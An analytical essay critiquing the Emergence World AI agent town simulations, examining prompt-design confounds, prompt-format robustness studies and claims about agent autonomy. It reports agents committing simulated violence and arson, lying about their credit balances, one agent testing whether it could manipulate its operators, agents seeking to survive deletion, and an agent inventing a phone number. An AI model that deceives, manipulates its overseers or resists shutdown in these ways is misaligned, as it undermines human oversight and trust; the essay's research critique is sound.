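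Here $\mu_m$ is the model's average over all reasonable designs, $b_{m,d}$ is the effect of this particular design on this model, and $\varepsilon_r$ is chance. Averaging over more runs shrinks only the last part. With enough runs, the gap between a Grok town and a Claude town of the same design settles at

$$(\mu_{\text{Grok}} - \mu_{\text{Claude}}) + (b_{\text{Grok},d} - b_{\text{Claude},d})$$

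If the world's design adds the same number of crimes to every town, the gap between towns stays the same, but the gap changes if one model follows a push from the design that another ignores. All five worlds of Emergence World started from one design, so even a hundred repeats of each could not show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves and how much from their different responses to that design.

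### What the prompt encourages

The world's design pushes agents' behavior most clearly in the text about the influence meter. Besides proposals and public posts, this text recommends asserting social dominance through physical interactions such as punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting and hugging. The next sentence calls physical violence criminal, so on every turn each agent reads that punching is both useful and a crime.

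A punch or a hug is a quicker way to gain influence than passing a law or writing a blog post, because it needs only a neighbour within reach. Hugs are legal, so an agent short of influence always had a fast alternative to violence, and another part of the prompt recommends hugs and kisses in capital letters.

The arson tool's description has a similar loophole. It limits the tool to characters intent on destruction or revenge, and an agent whose home has just burned down could reasonably conclude that it now qualifies.

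Some role descriptions go further. Anchor, the conflict mediator, is supposed to create "productive conflict", and the suggested means include physical confrontations and credit leverage. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is supposed to trade, expose or "weaponize" information. Flora may use its resources to destabilise rivals, and Mira, the behaviour analyst, sets up trust tests and spreads "strategic information". Only Lovely's description includes much restraint. Lovely is the city's conscience and asks whether the others should do what they are able to do.

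### Agents that repeat their instructions

Some of the agents' most quoted lines echo their role descriptions. Complacency is the enemy in Anchor's description, and on the first day in the Grok world Anchor hit Blackbox while shouting about punching "the complacency out". Flora's role includes tracking who is stagnating and pushing for taxes and bounties. That evening, Flora threatened Anchor over "stagnant pitches" and tax evasion.

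The peaceful town has similar echoes, such as Flora's tax on inaction. Anchor's law requiring public research claims to be testable also adds little to Article 3 of the original constitution, which already required a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration for a discovery to be recognised.

In both of these towns, Flora took up stagnation and taxes, which its role description supplied. The Grok version turned to threats and theft, while the Claude version drafted a bill. This contrast fits the idea that the design set the topic and the model influenced how Flora pursued it, but with one published run of each, it is only an illustration.

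The same doubt applies to the constructive behaviour in the mixed world, including the research by Lovely and Kade that Akkil and colleagues describe as "self-organized". The shared prompt praises scientific discovery as the richest calling in the town. Kade's role is to bet publicly on predictions and blog the results, and Lovely's is to preserve the town's history. Doing these things for two weeks shows that the two agents are persistent and competent, but it is harder to argue that they came up with the research programme themselves.

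### Bans missing from the printed rules

The printed rules treat violence, theft and arson as crimes but do not forbid deception or resource hoarding, although Akkil and colleagues list both among the explicit prohibitions. Article 5 of the constitution sets out how agents earn credits but does not limit how many they may keep.

Article 3 comes closest to a rule against lying, since it requires evidence for claims of progress, but it doesn't cover an agent that begs for credits while hiding its balance. The full tool catalogue may contain bans on such deception that the paper leaves out. If it doesn't, the Claude agents that lied about their balances broke no rule they had seen, so their lies are evidence about the model's honesty rather than its obedience.

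It is even less clear whether intimidation was against the rules. The prompt recommends it as a source of influence, and the next sentence criminalises only physical violence. The intimidation tool's description may add a warning, but the paper doesn't reproduce it. Kade's threat against Flora is one of the three violations behind the claim that a Claude agent drifted, but the rules may have allowed it and the prompt may have encouraged it.

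### Models with unequal settings

Grok answered without a separate reasoning stage, but Akkil and colleagues don't report how much the other three models reasoned before acting. If some of them reasoned by default, the comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of a setting that the experimenters could have changed.

This setting could matter in a town whose prompt both recommends and forbids punching. A model that works through the conflict may be more likely to choose a hug instead. Nobody has tested this in Emergence World. The second season used a reasoning version of Grok, but the model was also newer and the experiment had changed.

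Grok's identifier ends in "non-reasoning" in the list for the single-model worlds but not in the list for the mixed world. The mixed-world list also drops endings from the Claude and Gemini names, so this is probably an abbreviation. If it isn't, the Grok agents in the mixed world ran on a different version from those in the Grok world, and that could explain their large drop in violations without any influence from their neighbours. The logs of requests to the vendor would show which version ran.

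Telling each agent which model powers it may also affect its behaviour. The list of residents in the prompt doesn't name the other agents' models, so any effect should come through the agent's idea of itself. A simple test would be to tell some Grok agents that they run on Claude and some Claude agents that they run on Grok. If their behaviour shifted to match the label, part of the difference between the towns would come from the models' reputations.

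### Why encouragement is not enough

Akkil and colleagues have a good reply to this. The agents in the Claude world read the same texts for 15 days without committing a crime, so the texts alone were not enough to produce violence. Having a harmful action available is not enough either, as the almost unused sabotage option in The Energy Society also suggests.

The role descriptions don't predict the violence very well either. In the mixed world, Anchor, whose job is to create conflict, committed far fewer violations than Flora or Mira, which ran on the same model. Something else made the difference, perhaps an early quarrel or a habit that built up in an agent's memory.

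But the reply shows only that Claude agents stay peaceful under this text. It doesn't show that Grok agents would be violent without it, so it doesn't establish that the model alone is responsible. Testing that would take two more towns, one for each model, in which the prompt mentions punching only as a crime and the roles don't call for conflict. If the Grok town became peaceful, we could conclude that Grok agents follow an encouragement that Claude agents resist, which would still be a useful safety finding because companies write careless prompts too. If the Grok town stayed violent, the case against the model would be much stronger.

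For now, the published result comes from both the model and the design. Design alone can have large effects in a simulated society. In TerraLingua, adding one paragraph about creativity made populations die out early.

### One persona in three layouts

Changes much smaller than a paragraph can also matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how much the results of two simple simulations depend on details that researchers usually treat as interchangeable. They ran each condition 30 times and used the run as the unit of analysis.

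The first simulation is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both agents have the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a short paragraph, as a bullet list and as a table.

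Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.2. The drop was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A larger study that the same researchers published in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives nearly the same figures and adds those for the table:

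| Model | Change in cooperation with a bullet list (points) | Change with a table (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

Both columns are relative to the paragraph. The paragraph and the bullet list differ slightly in wording, but the layout itself must have mattered, because the table repeats the bullet list almost word for word and cooperation with GPT-5.2 was 74 points higher with the table than with the list. No layout makes agents selfish in general, because the table barely reduced cooperation with GPT-5.2 but reduced it as much as the bullet list did with Gemini.

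GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 percent with the bullet list. A team that ran only the paragraph version 30 times would have reported, with a small margin of error, that GPT-5.2 agents almost always cooperate, while a team that ran only the bullet list would have reported that they mostly defect. The gap in cooperation between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek also changes by 74 percentage points depending on the version, so the effect of this design choice doesn't cancel out when the two models are compared.

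### What interaction does to a small change

Ye and colleagues also had a single agent play against four fixed programs, including one that always cooperates and one that copies the agent's last move. Against these programs, switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 points between two agents. The effect was also larger between two agents for Claude (78 points, compared with 32 against the programs) and Gemini (36, compared with 7), but it was smaller for DeepSeek (1, compared with 10). One plausible reason for the increases is that an agent that defects a little more often gives its partner a reason to defect too.

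Interaction between agents can also hide a difference. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points against the programs but by only 1 point between two agents. A researcher who tested only single agents would have missed most of the bullet list's effect on the pair and expected a large effect from the table that did not occur.

However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of interaction. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the agents with the table must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Yet two agents with the table cooperated 97 percent of the time with each other, so they must usually have cooperated in the first round, before either had seen a move.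 The prompts, or the runs behind the two papers, must have differed in some other way. One difference is that the other player is an "opponent" in the game histories of one set-up and the "other agent" in those of the other. Given how much a bullet list can affect behavior, that difference in wording might be enough to explain the discrepancy.

### Changes that did little, at least in May

Some details mattered less. In May, Ye and colleagues found that most changes to how the program presented earlier rounds to the agent (as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics) moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In the October figures, describing defection as exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, and no change in the description of the game moved any other model's cooperation by more than 9. Oddly, the moral description affected GPT-5.2 much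 less than a bullet list did.

Their other simulation is a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI. The agents post, repost and reply over 15 rounds, and the researchers measure how much the agents favour others who share their opinion. The score is 0 if agents respond to others regardless of opinion and 1 if they respond only to their own side. In May, with GPT-5.2, the score did not change significantly with whether agents were active in 30 or 50 percent of rounds, or whether they remembered two rounds or four. Showing them ten posts instead of five raised it from 0.247 to 0.277.

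In October, these results partly reversed. More frequent activity now raised the score for all four model families, by 0.07 for GPT-5.2 and by about 0.10 for the others. A longer memory raised it for three of them. The number of posts, which had affected GPT-5.2's score in May, now changed it by only 0.001. In October, Ye and colleagues matched runs by random seed and used statistical tests that use this matching, which may explain why they detected new effects. It doesn't explain why the effect of the number of posts disappeared, but that effect may have been due to chance, since the May analysis didn't correct for the number of tests.

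The October study also compared a bullet list with prose in the social network. With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action with both formats in 99.7 percent of cases but directed it at the same person in only 55.1 percent, and the score fell by 0.19. A researcher who checked only the type of action would have thought the two versions equivalent.

Both simulations are short and simple, and neither shows how a prompt's layout would affect a town over two weeks. Emergence World gives every agent its needs as a bullet list and its role as a paragraph, and nobody knows whether swapping the two formats would change anything.

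### An audit card for one claim

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers vary such details on purpose before they draw conclusions, which they call a robustness audit. Their checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), separates changes to the simulated system from changes to how the program presents the same system to the model. The system has eight dimensions:

- At the level of the agent, these are the model and its settings, the agent's persona and goals, its beliefs and reasoning, and its memory.
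- At the level of interaction, they are the rules for who acts when and the design of any intervention.
- At the level of the whole world, they are its structure and its population.

Presentation consists of the format, the wording, the order and placement of instructions, how the program displays past events, and the order in which interactions begin.

No study can vary everything, so how much to vary depends on the claim. Researchers who use a simulation to suggest a hypothesis need only show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. Explaining why something happens requires more testing, and advising on policy requires the most.

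The accompanying *Social Simulation Audit Card* has five steps. The researcher states the claim, chooses the changes to test, fixes the details and criteria in advance, reports how much the outcome moved, and limits the conclusion to fit the results. The researcher also decides whether each change is relevant to the claim. The verdict is *scope-limited* if the claim holds only under certain relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if it fails when an irrelevant detail changes. The other two possible verdicts are *robust* and *inconclusive*.

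A suitable claim to audit from Emergence World is that a high crime count under identical rules comes from the model, not the environment. For the two most different towns, the claim is that Grok agents commit more crimes than Claude agents because of the model. This claim is causal, so the audit should be fairly demanding. The criterion might be that the Grok town has at least one more crime per agent-day than the Claude town over the first four days. In the published runs, the gap was about 4.6 crimes per agent-day.

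| Change to both towns | TRAILS dimension | Relevant to the claim? | Verdict if the gap disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the roles as bullet lists | Format | No | Implementation-sensitive |
| Remove the line naming the model | Persona | No | Implementation-sensitive |
| Remove punching and intimidating from the sources of influence | World structure | Yes | Limited to towns that reward aggression |
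| Replace the roles that call for conflict | Persona and goals | Yes | Limited to populations with such roles |
| Give both models the same reasoning setting | Model and settings | Yes | Limited to the settings used |

No results exist yet for any of these rows, so the verdict is inconclusive. The audit would be affordable. Running the original design and the five changed ones five times with each of two models would take 60 runs. At the $50 per simulated day assumed earlier for a town of ten agents, 60 four-day runs would cost $12,000. Testing one change at a time could still miss changes that matter only in combination, such as aggressive roles together with a reward for aggression.

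The card's weak point is its relevance column, because the researcher fills it in. Akkil and colleagues could argue that every line of their prompt is part of the world they meant to study, and then no result could count as implementation-sensitive. The card does require researchers to decide relevance in advance, which at least prevents them from choosing the more favorable label after seeing the results.

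Ye and colleagues designed the card for simulations of people, and they exclude simulations of game agents such as Project Sid. Its results have to be interpreted differently when the agents themselves are the subject. If formatting the prompt as a bullet list changes how simulated voters behave, the simulation is a poor guide to real voters. The same effect in a company's own agents is a finding about those agents, and the company would want to know about it before anyone reformats the prompt.

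### Emergence or a familiar story

Even a result that holds under every change of wording may not come from the agents' interaction. Language models learn from text that includes novels about lawless towns, histories of new constitutions and textbooks on cooperation. An agent placed in a town with scarce money, a police station and a tool for arson may recognise a familiar kind of story and continue it.

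Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, separate problems that a better design can fix, such as prompt wording, from problems in the models themselves, such as this kind of recall. They also point out that language models tend to behave like an average person, with too little variety. In their review of 21 studies, fewer than half checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variety than among people. When the members of a group are nearly identical, one can often predict the group's behaviour from a single member, which leaves less for interaction to explain.

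Researchers have already argued about this in a simpler setting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name from a list, and the whole population came to share one. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the results would look the same if the models were reproducing something from their training data (data leakage). In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agree that such contamination is an important problem but maintain that it does not explain their main results.

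Both sides could be partly right. A model may have learned in training that groups in such games end up agreeing, while which name wins depends on the early rounds. The same could be true of a simulated town. It is not surprising that agents with a town hall pass laws, since their models were trained on text about town halls. Which laws they pass and who feuds with whom are more likely to have come from the interaction.

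Changing the names of things is a weak test, because agents that behave the same way in a renamed town may simply have recognised the scenario. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can infer a scenario even after researchers remove the identifying details. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that test questions that leaked into training data can raise a model's scores even when they are paraphrased or translated.

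A better starting point is to test the model without interaction. Researchers could take the prompt that Flora received on the first day in the Claude world, delete all messages from other agents, and give it to the model 200 times. At the assumed price of 3.75 cents per call, this would cost $7.50. If the model nearly always proposes a tax on inaction, the proposal did not depend on interaction with other agents. Repeating the test without the mention of taxes in Flora's role would show how much of the idea came from that line and how much from the rest of the prompt or from training.

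Researchers could also build a world where the lesson of a familiar story is wrong. In most stories about a shared pasture, the lesson is that everyone should limit grazing. If grass in a simulated pasture grew back faster the more the animals grazed, groups that followed this lesson would do badly. A group that began grazing more after a few rounds would be responding to conditions in the simulation. A single agent could learn this too, so the experiment would need a one-agent version to show what the group added.

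The most direct experiment would vary the training data, as *Chasing Shadows* (2025) did in a study of mistakes in security research. The researchers trained programs to find flaws in code and added 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the test questions to the training data. Accuracy rose in almost a straight line, and adding just 20 percent raised the score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a simulated society, researchers could invent a custom that exists nowhere, such as making thieves plant a tree, and write stories about it. They would train copies of a small open model on different amounts of these stories, including none, and use each copy to run several towns with interacting agents and several with isolated ones. If the custom appeared only in copies trained on the stories, and more often in those trained on more of them, the models would be retrieving it from their training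 data. This would show how easily a story turns into a social institution, but not whether any particular institution in Emergence World came from one. To test that for a tax on idleness, for example, researchers would have to remove texts about such taxes from the training data and train a model from scratch. If the tax still appeared, and only when agents could interact, that would be the best evidence of emergence.

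This can't be done with the commercial models in Emergence World, because outsiders can't change their training data. But researchers could still test whether the crimes depend on the lawless-town setting. They could keep the rules of the simulation and replace the town with an office, where agents could take one another's budgets instead of picking pockets and lock shared folders instead of burning buildings. If the Grok agents stole in the town but not in the office, the setting would have had a large effect on their behavior, and the town would be a poor guide to how they behave at work.

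## What do unattended simulations tell us about agents' autonomy?

Calling an agent autonomous can mean at least four things: that it runs without human input, stays coherent over time, sets its own goals, or follows the rules when nobody intervenes. An agent can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World ran without human input and committed only two crimes, but they weren't coherent enough to keep themselves alive. The OECD monitor's entry on the study mixes several of these meanings when it describes the agents as autonomous systems that perform complex tasks and make decisions independently.

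### What the program does for the agents

The easiest part of autonomy to observe is whether agents run without human input. Euronews (2026) describes the agents of Emergence World as acting over long periods without human interference, and this could be checked against a complete log. But the program kept the agents going. It started every turn, and the prompt warned each agent that it would lose energy for empty talk and passive watching. If the program had stopped calling an agent, the agent would have done nothing. Agents that can decide when to stop sometimes stop too soon. In the AI Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early, and Kozobarich reports that only repeated reminders brought it back to work.

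Researchers can judge whether an agent stays coherent by comparing what it plans, says and does on different days. The prompt also contributes a lot to this coherence. Each resident has a long-term aim, called its "north star". Flora's is an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. The program repeats this aim on every turn, along with the agent's memories and relationships, so an agent that still pursues it on day 15 has just been reminded of it. To find out how much the model contributes, researchers could delete the role description after the first day and leave the agent only what it had written itself.

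A group can also lose sight of its purpose while every member keeps working. As Kozobarich recounts, the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

It is harder to tell whether an agent has set its own goals. Akkil and colleagues point out that the town as a whole had no goal, but the prompt gave its residents many: a north star, four needs, the threat "YOU WILL DIE" if their energy ran out, a section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", and an "ultimate goal" to live, explore and thrive. The best evidence that an agent chose its own goal would be a goal that nothing in this text suggests.

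Akkil and colleagues describe a possible example of autonomy. Mira, the behaviour analyst agent, began testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate the people running the simulation. This required an awareness of the simulation's limits that the researchers say they did not explicitly program. But Mira's job was already to run social experiments, so it only added the choice of humans as subjects.

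Researchers can count how often agents break the rules when nobody intervenes, but the count depends on the opportunities the designers created. People stayed out of the town's affairs, but neighbours could retaliate, and hidden system agents screened proposals and blog posts. Mira's experiment on its operators raises a further problem, since an agent that knows people are watching can't show how it behaves when it believes nobody is.

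Kokku told Shaastra that developers need to understand how to let agents be as autonomous as possible while bounding that autonomy. These aims are compatible because autonomy can mean more than one thing. A company can want agents that need less human input but stick more closely to its goals and rules, so a study has to report on the two separately.

### Mira's vote

Emergence AI's boldest claim about autonomy is that Mira's removal from the town was the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate", according to the business site Verdict. In two sentences of their blog post, Akkil and colleagues say that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after a breakdown in governance and in its relationships, and that it described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Their much longer paper does not describe the vote.

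The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* that Mira and Flora fell in love, despaired of the town's government, and set fire to the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower. Mira then broke up with Flora and sent a last message, which the security company Malwarebytes gives in English as "See you in the permanent archive." Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner but doesn't say whether the vote passed.

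The reports disagree about where this happened. Malwarebytes and *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, an article on the Romanian site Ziare.com, place it in the all-Gemini world. That can't be right for the published runs, because all ten residents of that world survived. Verdict places it in the mixed world, where Mira and Flora both ran on Gemini and seven agents died.

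The neighbours had good reasons to want Mira gone. In the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues counted 102 violations by Mira, including 66 acts of violence or intimidation, 25 arsons and 11 thefts.

Under the voting rule, some of the other agents must have supported Mira's removal. Three residents survived the run, so the town had between four and ten members when it removed Mira, and a proposal needed between three and seven votes. If Mira's vote was decisive, between two and six other agents had already backed the proposal. One of them probably wrote it, because an author's vote counts from the start and so can't be the vote that carries the proposal. (If "decisive" only means that the proposal would have failed without Mira's vote, Mira could have been the author.) Mira therefore seems to have agreed to an expulsion that several neighbours wanted, which is less dramatic than a suicide.

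Mira called the ordinary voting tool, and the town hall administrator, a hidden language-model agent, was responsible for carrying out the removal, so Mira did not delete itself either. An agent could have died without anyone's agreement by not recharging its energy. All ten GPT-5-mini agents died after failing to do what survival required, and the company did not describe that as self-termination. In The Energy Society, some agents gave away energy until the program deactivated them. Whether Mira was the first therefore depends on what counts as self-termination.

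Mira's "termination" meant only that the program stopped giving turns to one character with one set of memories. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, was unaffected, and another Mira in the Gemini world remained active until the end of the run.

### Choice, role-play or confusion

*The World that deleted itself*, an essay in the newsletter Beyond the Algorithm, presents the vote as Mira's decision that leaving a collapsing society was better than going on. Some evidence supports this reading. Mira gave a reason in its diary, and the vote went against the prompt's instruction to live. Few other episodes in the study show an agent departing so clearly from its stated goal.

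But the same passage of the prompt tells agents to do what they believe is best for themselves, the community and the city. An agent with 102 violations could have taken that as a reason to go. Mira also had to vote one way or the other under the constitution. Antena 3 and Malwarebytes both mention guilt, but neither the diary line nor the last message does.

Role-play explains Mira's behavior at least as well as choice does. Language models have learned from many stories about doomed lovers who turn to crime, and the program supplied much of this plot. "Romantic partner" is one of the 20 labels an agent can give a relationship, and the prompt urges agents in capital letters to hug, kiss and flirt. Once Mira's memories and relationship record described a tragic romance, later prompts would have included that description, and a tragic ending was a natural continuation. It may be impossible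 to separate role-play from choice completely, because the model has little besides the character and its history to base a decision on.

Mira may also have misunderstood what removal meant. The prompt says that an agent dies when its energy reaches zero, but neither the published prompt nor the original constitution explains what happens to an agent the town votes out. Article 4 says agents may fork, rename or redefine themselves and that their responsibilities continue across versions. Mira's full name is Mira v0.01, which sounds like the first version of several. The town also has an archive, with tools for publishing and searching. "See you in the permanent archive" could be a metaphor, or Mira could have expected to continue there in some form.

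A cheap experiment could help distinguish between these readings. Researchers would restore the last prompt before the vote and send it to Gemini 3 Flash 200 times unchanged and 200 times with each of three changes.

| Change to the prompt | Result to look for | Reading it would support |
|---|---|---|
| State that removal is permanent and that nothing continues in the archive | Far fewer votes for removal | Confusion about the rules |
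| Replace the romance and the diary with a neutral list of events | Far fewer votes for removal | Role-play |
| Put another agent with the same criminal record up for removal | About as many votes for removal | Mira judged itself as it would judge any offender |

If none of the changes made much difference to the vote, that would strengthen the case that it was a considered choice. The unchanged prompt might be the most informative. If the model voted for removal in only five of 200 attempts with it, the original vote was largely a matter of chance, regardless of the reason recorded in the diary. All 800 calls would cost $30 at the 3.75 cents per call assumed earlier, but outsiders can't run this test without the full logs.

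If the company's account is accurate, the run shows that an agent on Gemini 3 Flash, with this prompt, history and voting rule, can vote for its own removal. One run can't show how often such an agent would do so, why this one did, or whether an agent in a different setting would do anything similar.

### Would agents behave this way at work?

Live Science reports that Emergence World's makers consider it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. In *Fortune*, Angelo connects the results to companies such as ServiceNow, which is deploying AI specialists that complete whole business processes without people. Angelo also cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21 percent of companies reported mature governance for the risks of AI agents. The lack of mature governance deserves attention whatever happened in the simulation. But the simulation is evidence about those companies'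 agents only if behaviour in it carries over to business settings.

An agent may not treat the town as real. The prompt describes it as an AI agent in "an agent civilization", and the arson tool's description refers to "your character". Antena 3 reports that one group apparently began to realise it might be in a simulation, and Akkil and colleagues write that agents recognised the existence of other "worlds" and tried to interact with them. The prompt makes it likely that at least some agents would draw such conclusions.

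Agents that suspect they are in a simulation or a test could behave better or worse than they otherwise would, and Akkil and colleagues don't report how often agents suspected this. An agent that thinks researchers are checking its safety may behave better than it would at work, while one that thinks it is in a game may burn down a library when it would never do so in reality. The Claude town's lack of crime could therefore make Claude look safer than it is, and the Grok town's crimes could make Grok look more dangerous than it is. Researchers could search the agents' diaries and plans for mentions of tests or simulations and compare crime rates before and after those mentions, although this would miss any agent that had the suspicion but didn't write it down.

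Real workplaces also have different tools, stakes and safeguards. An agent that handles invoices has no tool for arson and doesn't die if it does nothing, but it may be able to email strangers or delete files that people need. Its employer can restrict its permissions, review large payments and switch it off. These differences could make the agent safer or more dangerous than it would be in the town.

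Either season of Emergence World, taken alone, could mislead a company that wants to know whether agents will accept being shut down. In the first, the agent Mira voted for its own removal. In the second, Bloomberg reported, agents that believed people might end the experiment looked for ways to survive deletion. The models and circumstances differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither is a safe basis for a prediction.

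In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested agents in conditions closer to a workplace. They gave the agents lasting memories, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord in a live laboratory, and then looked for ways to make them fail. In one scenario that Kozobarich describes, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. This would count as a success if only outcomes were measured, but both agents had relied on the same sign of identity, which might itself have been compromised, and they treated their agreement as a second check.

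### Where to put the limits

Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. They argue that people can't review every action without slowing the agents down to human speed, that mathematical results show training and filtering alone can't guarantee safety, and that a model that is safe by itself may become harmful among other agents. They propose four layers of protection: a well-trained model, software in the environment that blocks dangerous actions, oversight of the agent population, and monitoring from outside.

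Nitta, Emergence AI's chief executive, says in Verdict's report that no amount of model-level guardrails will keep such systems predictable over time. Nitta recommends combining language models with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system stays within stated limits, and calls this approach "neuroformal". Emergence AI builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses, so it stands to gain if companies accept this argument.

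The case for limits in software is good, but it hardly depends on the simulation. It was already clear that an agent without access to a payment system can't make payments. A simple check in the program could have kept Mira from voting on its own removal or required a person to approve the result. Whether the designers should have wanted to prevent that vote is a harder question, and formal methods can't answer it.

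Nitta's explanation of the misconduct is less convincing. According to the Ziare.com article, Nitta says the agents were not consciously rebelling, but that over long chains of decisions their reasoning becomes so complex that they lose track of the original safety instructions. However, the program repeated its warnings about violence and theft in every prompt, and the Grok agents broke the rules within hours. The explanation fits the Gemini world better, where flagged actions per day roughly doubled in the second half of the run, but accumulated grudges could also have caused that increase.

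It is also unclear how much monitoring could achieve. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues write that agent societies reach sudden tipping points, so an operator who watches and then steps in may be too late. In the paper, they suggest that data from the first days could give early warning. A company would want to know which is right before dividing its spending between monitoring and hard limits. The published runs only weakly support all-or-nothing tipping points, since three agents remained in the mixed world and all the agents in the Gemini world survived despite constant crime.

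### Tests in real settings

Researchers who doubt that simulated behaviour carries over to the real world can also study agents there. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving agents long, messy tasks in real settings and studying their logs closely. They argue that ordinary benchmark scores can be too high, because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Scores can also be too low, because an agent may fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a website's check that its visitors are human.

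They describe such evaluations along five dimensions, and Emergence World matches them only in part:

| Dimension | Typical open-world evaluation | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Real users, services or platforms | A simulated town with live news, weather and internet searches |
| Complexity and duration | A task that would take a person days or weeks | About 15 days, with no overall task |
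| Number of tasks | One or a few | One town design, run with five populations |
| Human intervention | Allowed when an obstacle is irrelevant to the ability under test | None reported |
| Method | Close study of the logs | Mostly counts, with a few episodes in detail |

Kapoor and colleagues help an agent past irrelevant obstacles because they want to know the most it can achieve. People who run a simulation unattended want to know what agents do when nobody helps or corrects them.

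In the first test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were stored. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to developing the app. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, which suggests that an agent can run for a long time without people while doing very little.

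The agent also invented a phone number for the review process. Agents in the Claude town similarly lied about having no credits to get help. These two cases show that agents make false statements to get what they need outside simulated towns as well as in them, but they don't establish a general tendency.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have the usual limits of having only a few runs and can't be used to rank models. Such tests are also hard to repeat because the internet changes, and often the only account of an experiment comes from the people who ran it.

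Emergence World shares most of these weaknesses, but its designers can restart the town from the same state as often as their budget allows, which nobody can do with the App Store. Simulations are therefore better for finding out what triggers a behaviour, such as lying to get past an obstacle. Researchers could then look for the same behaviour in a few real deployments of the same model.
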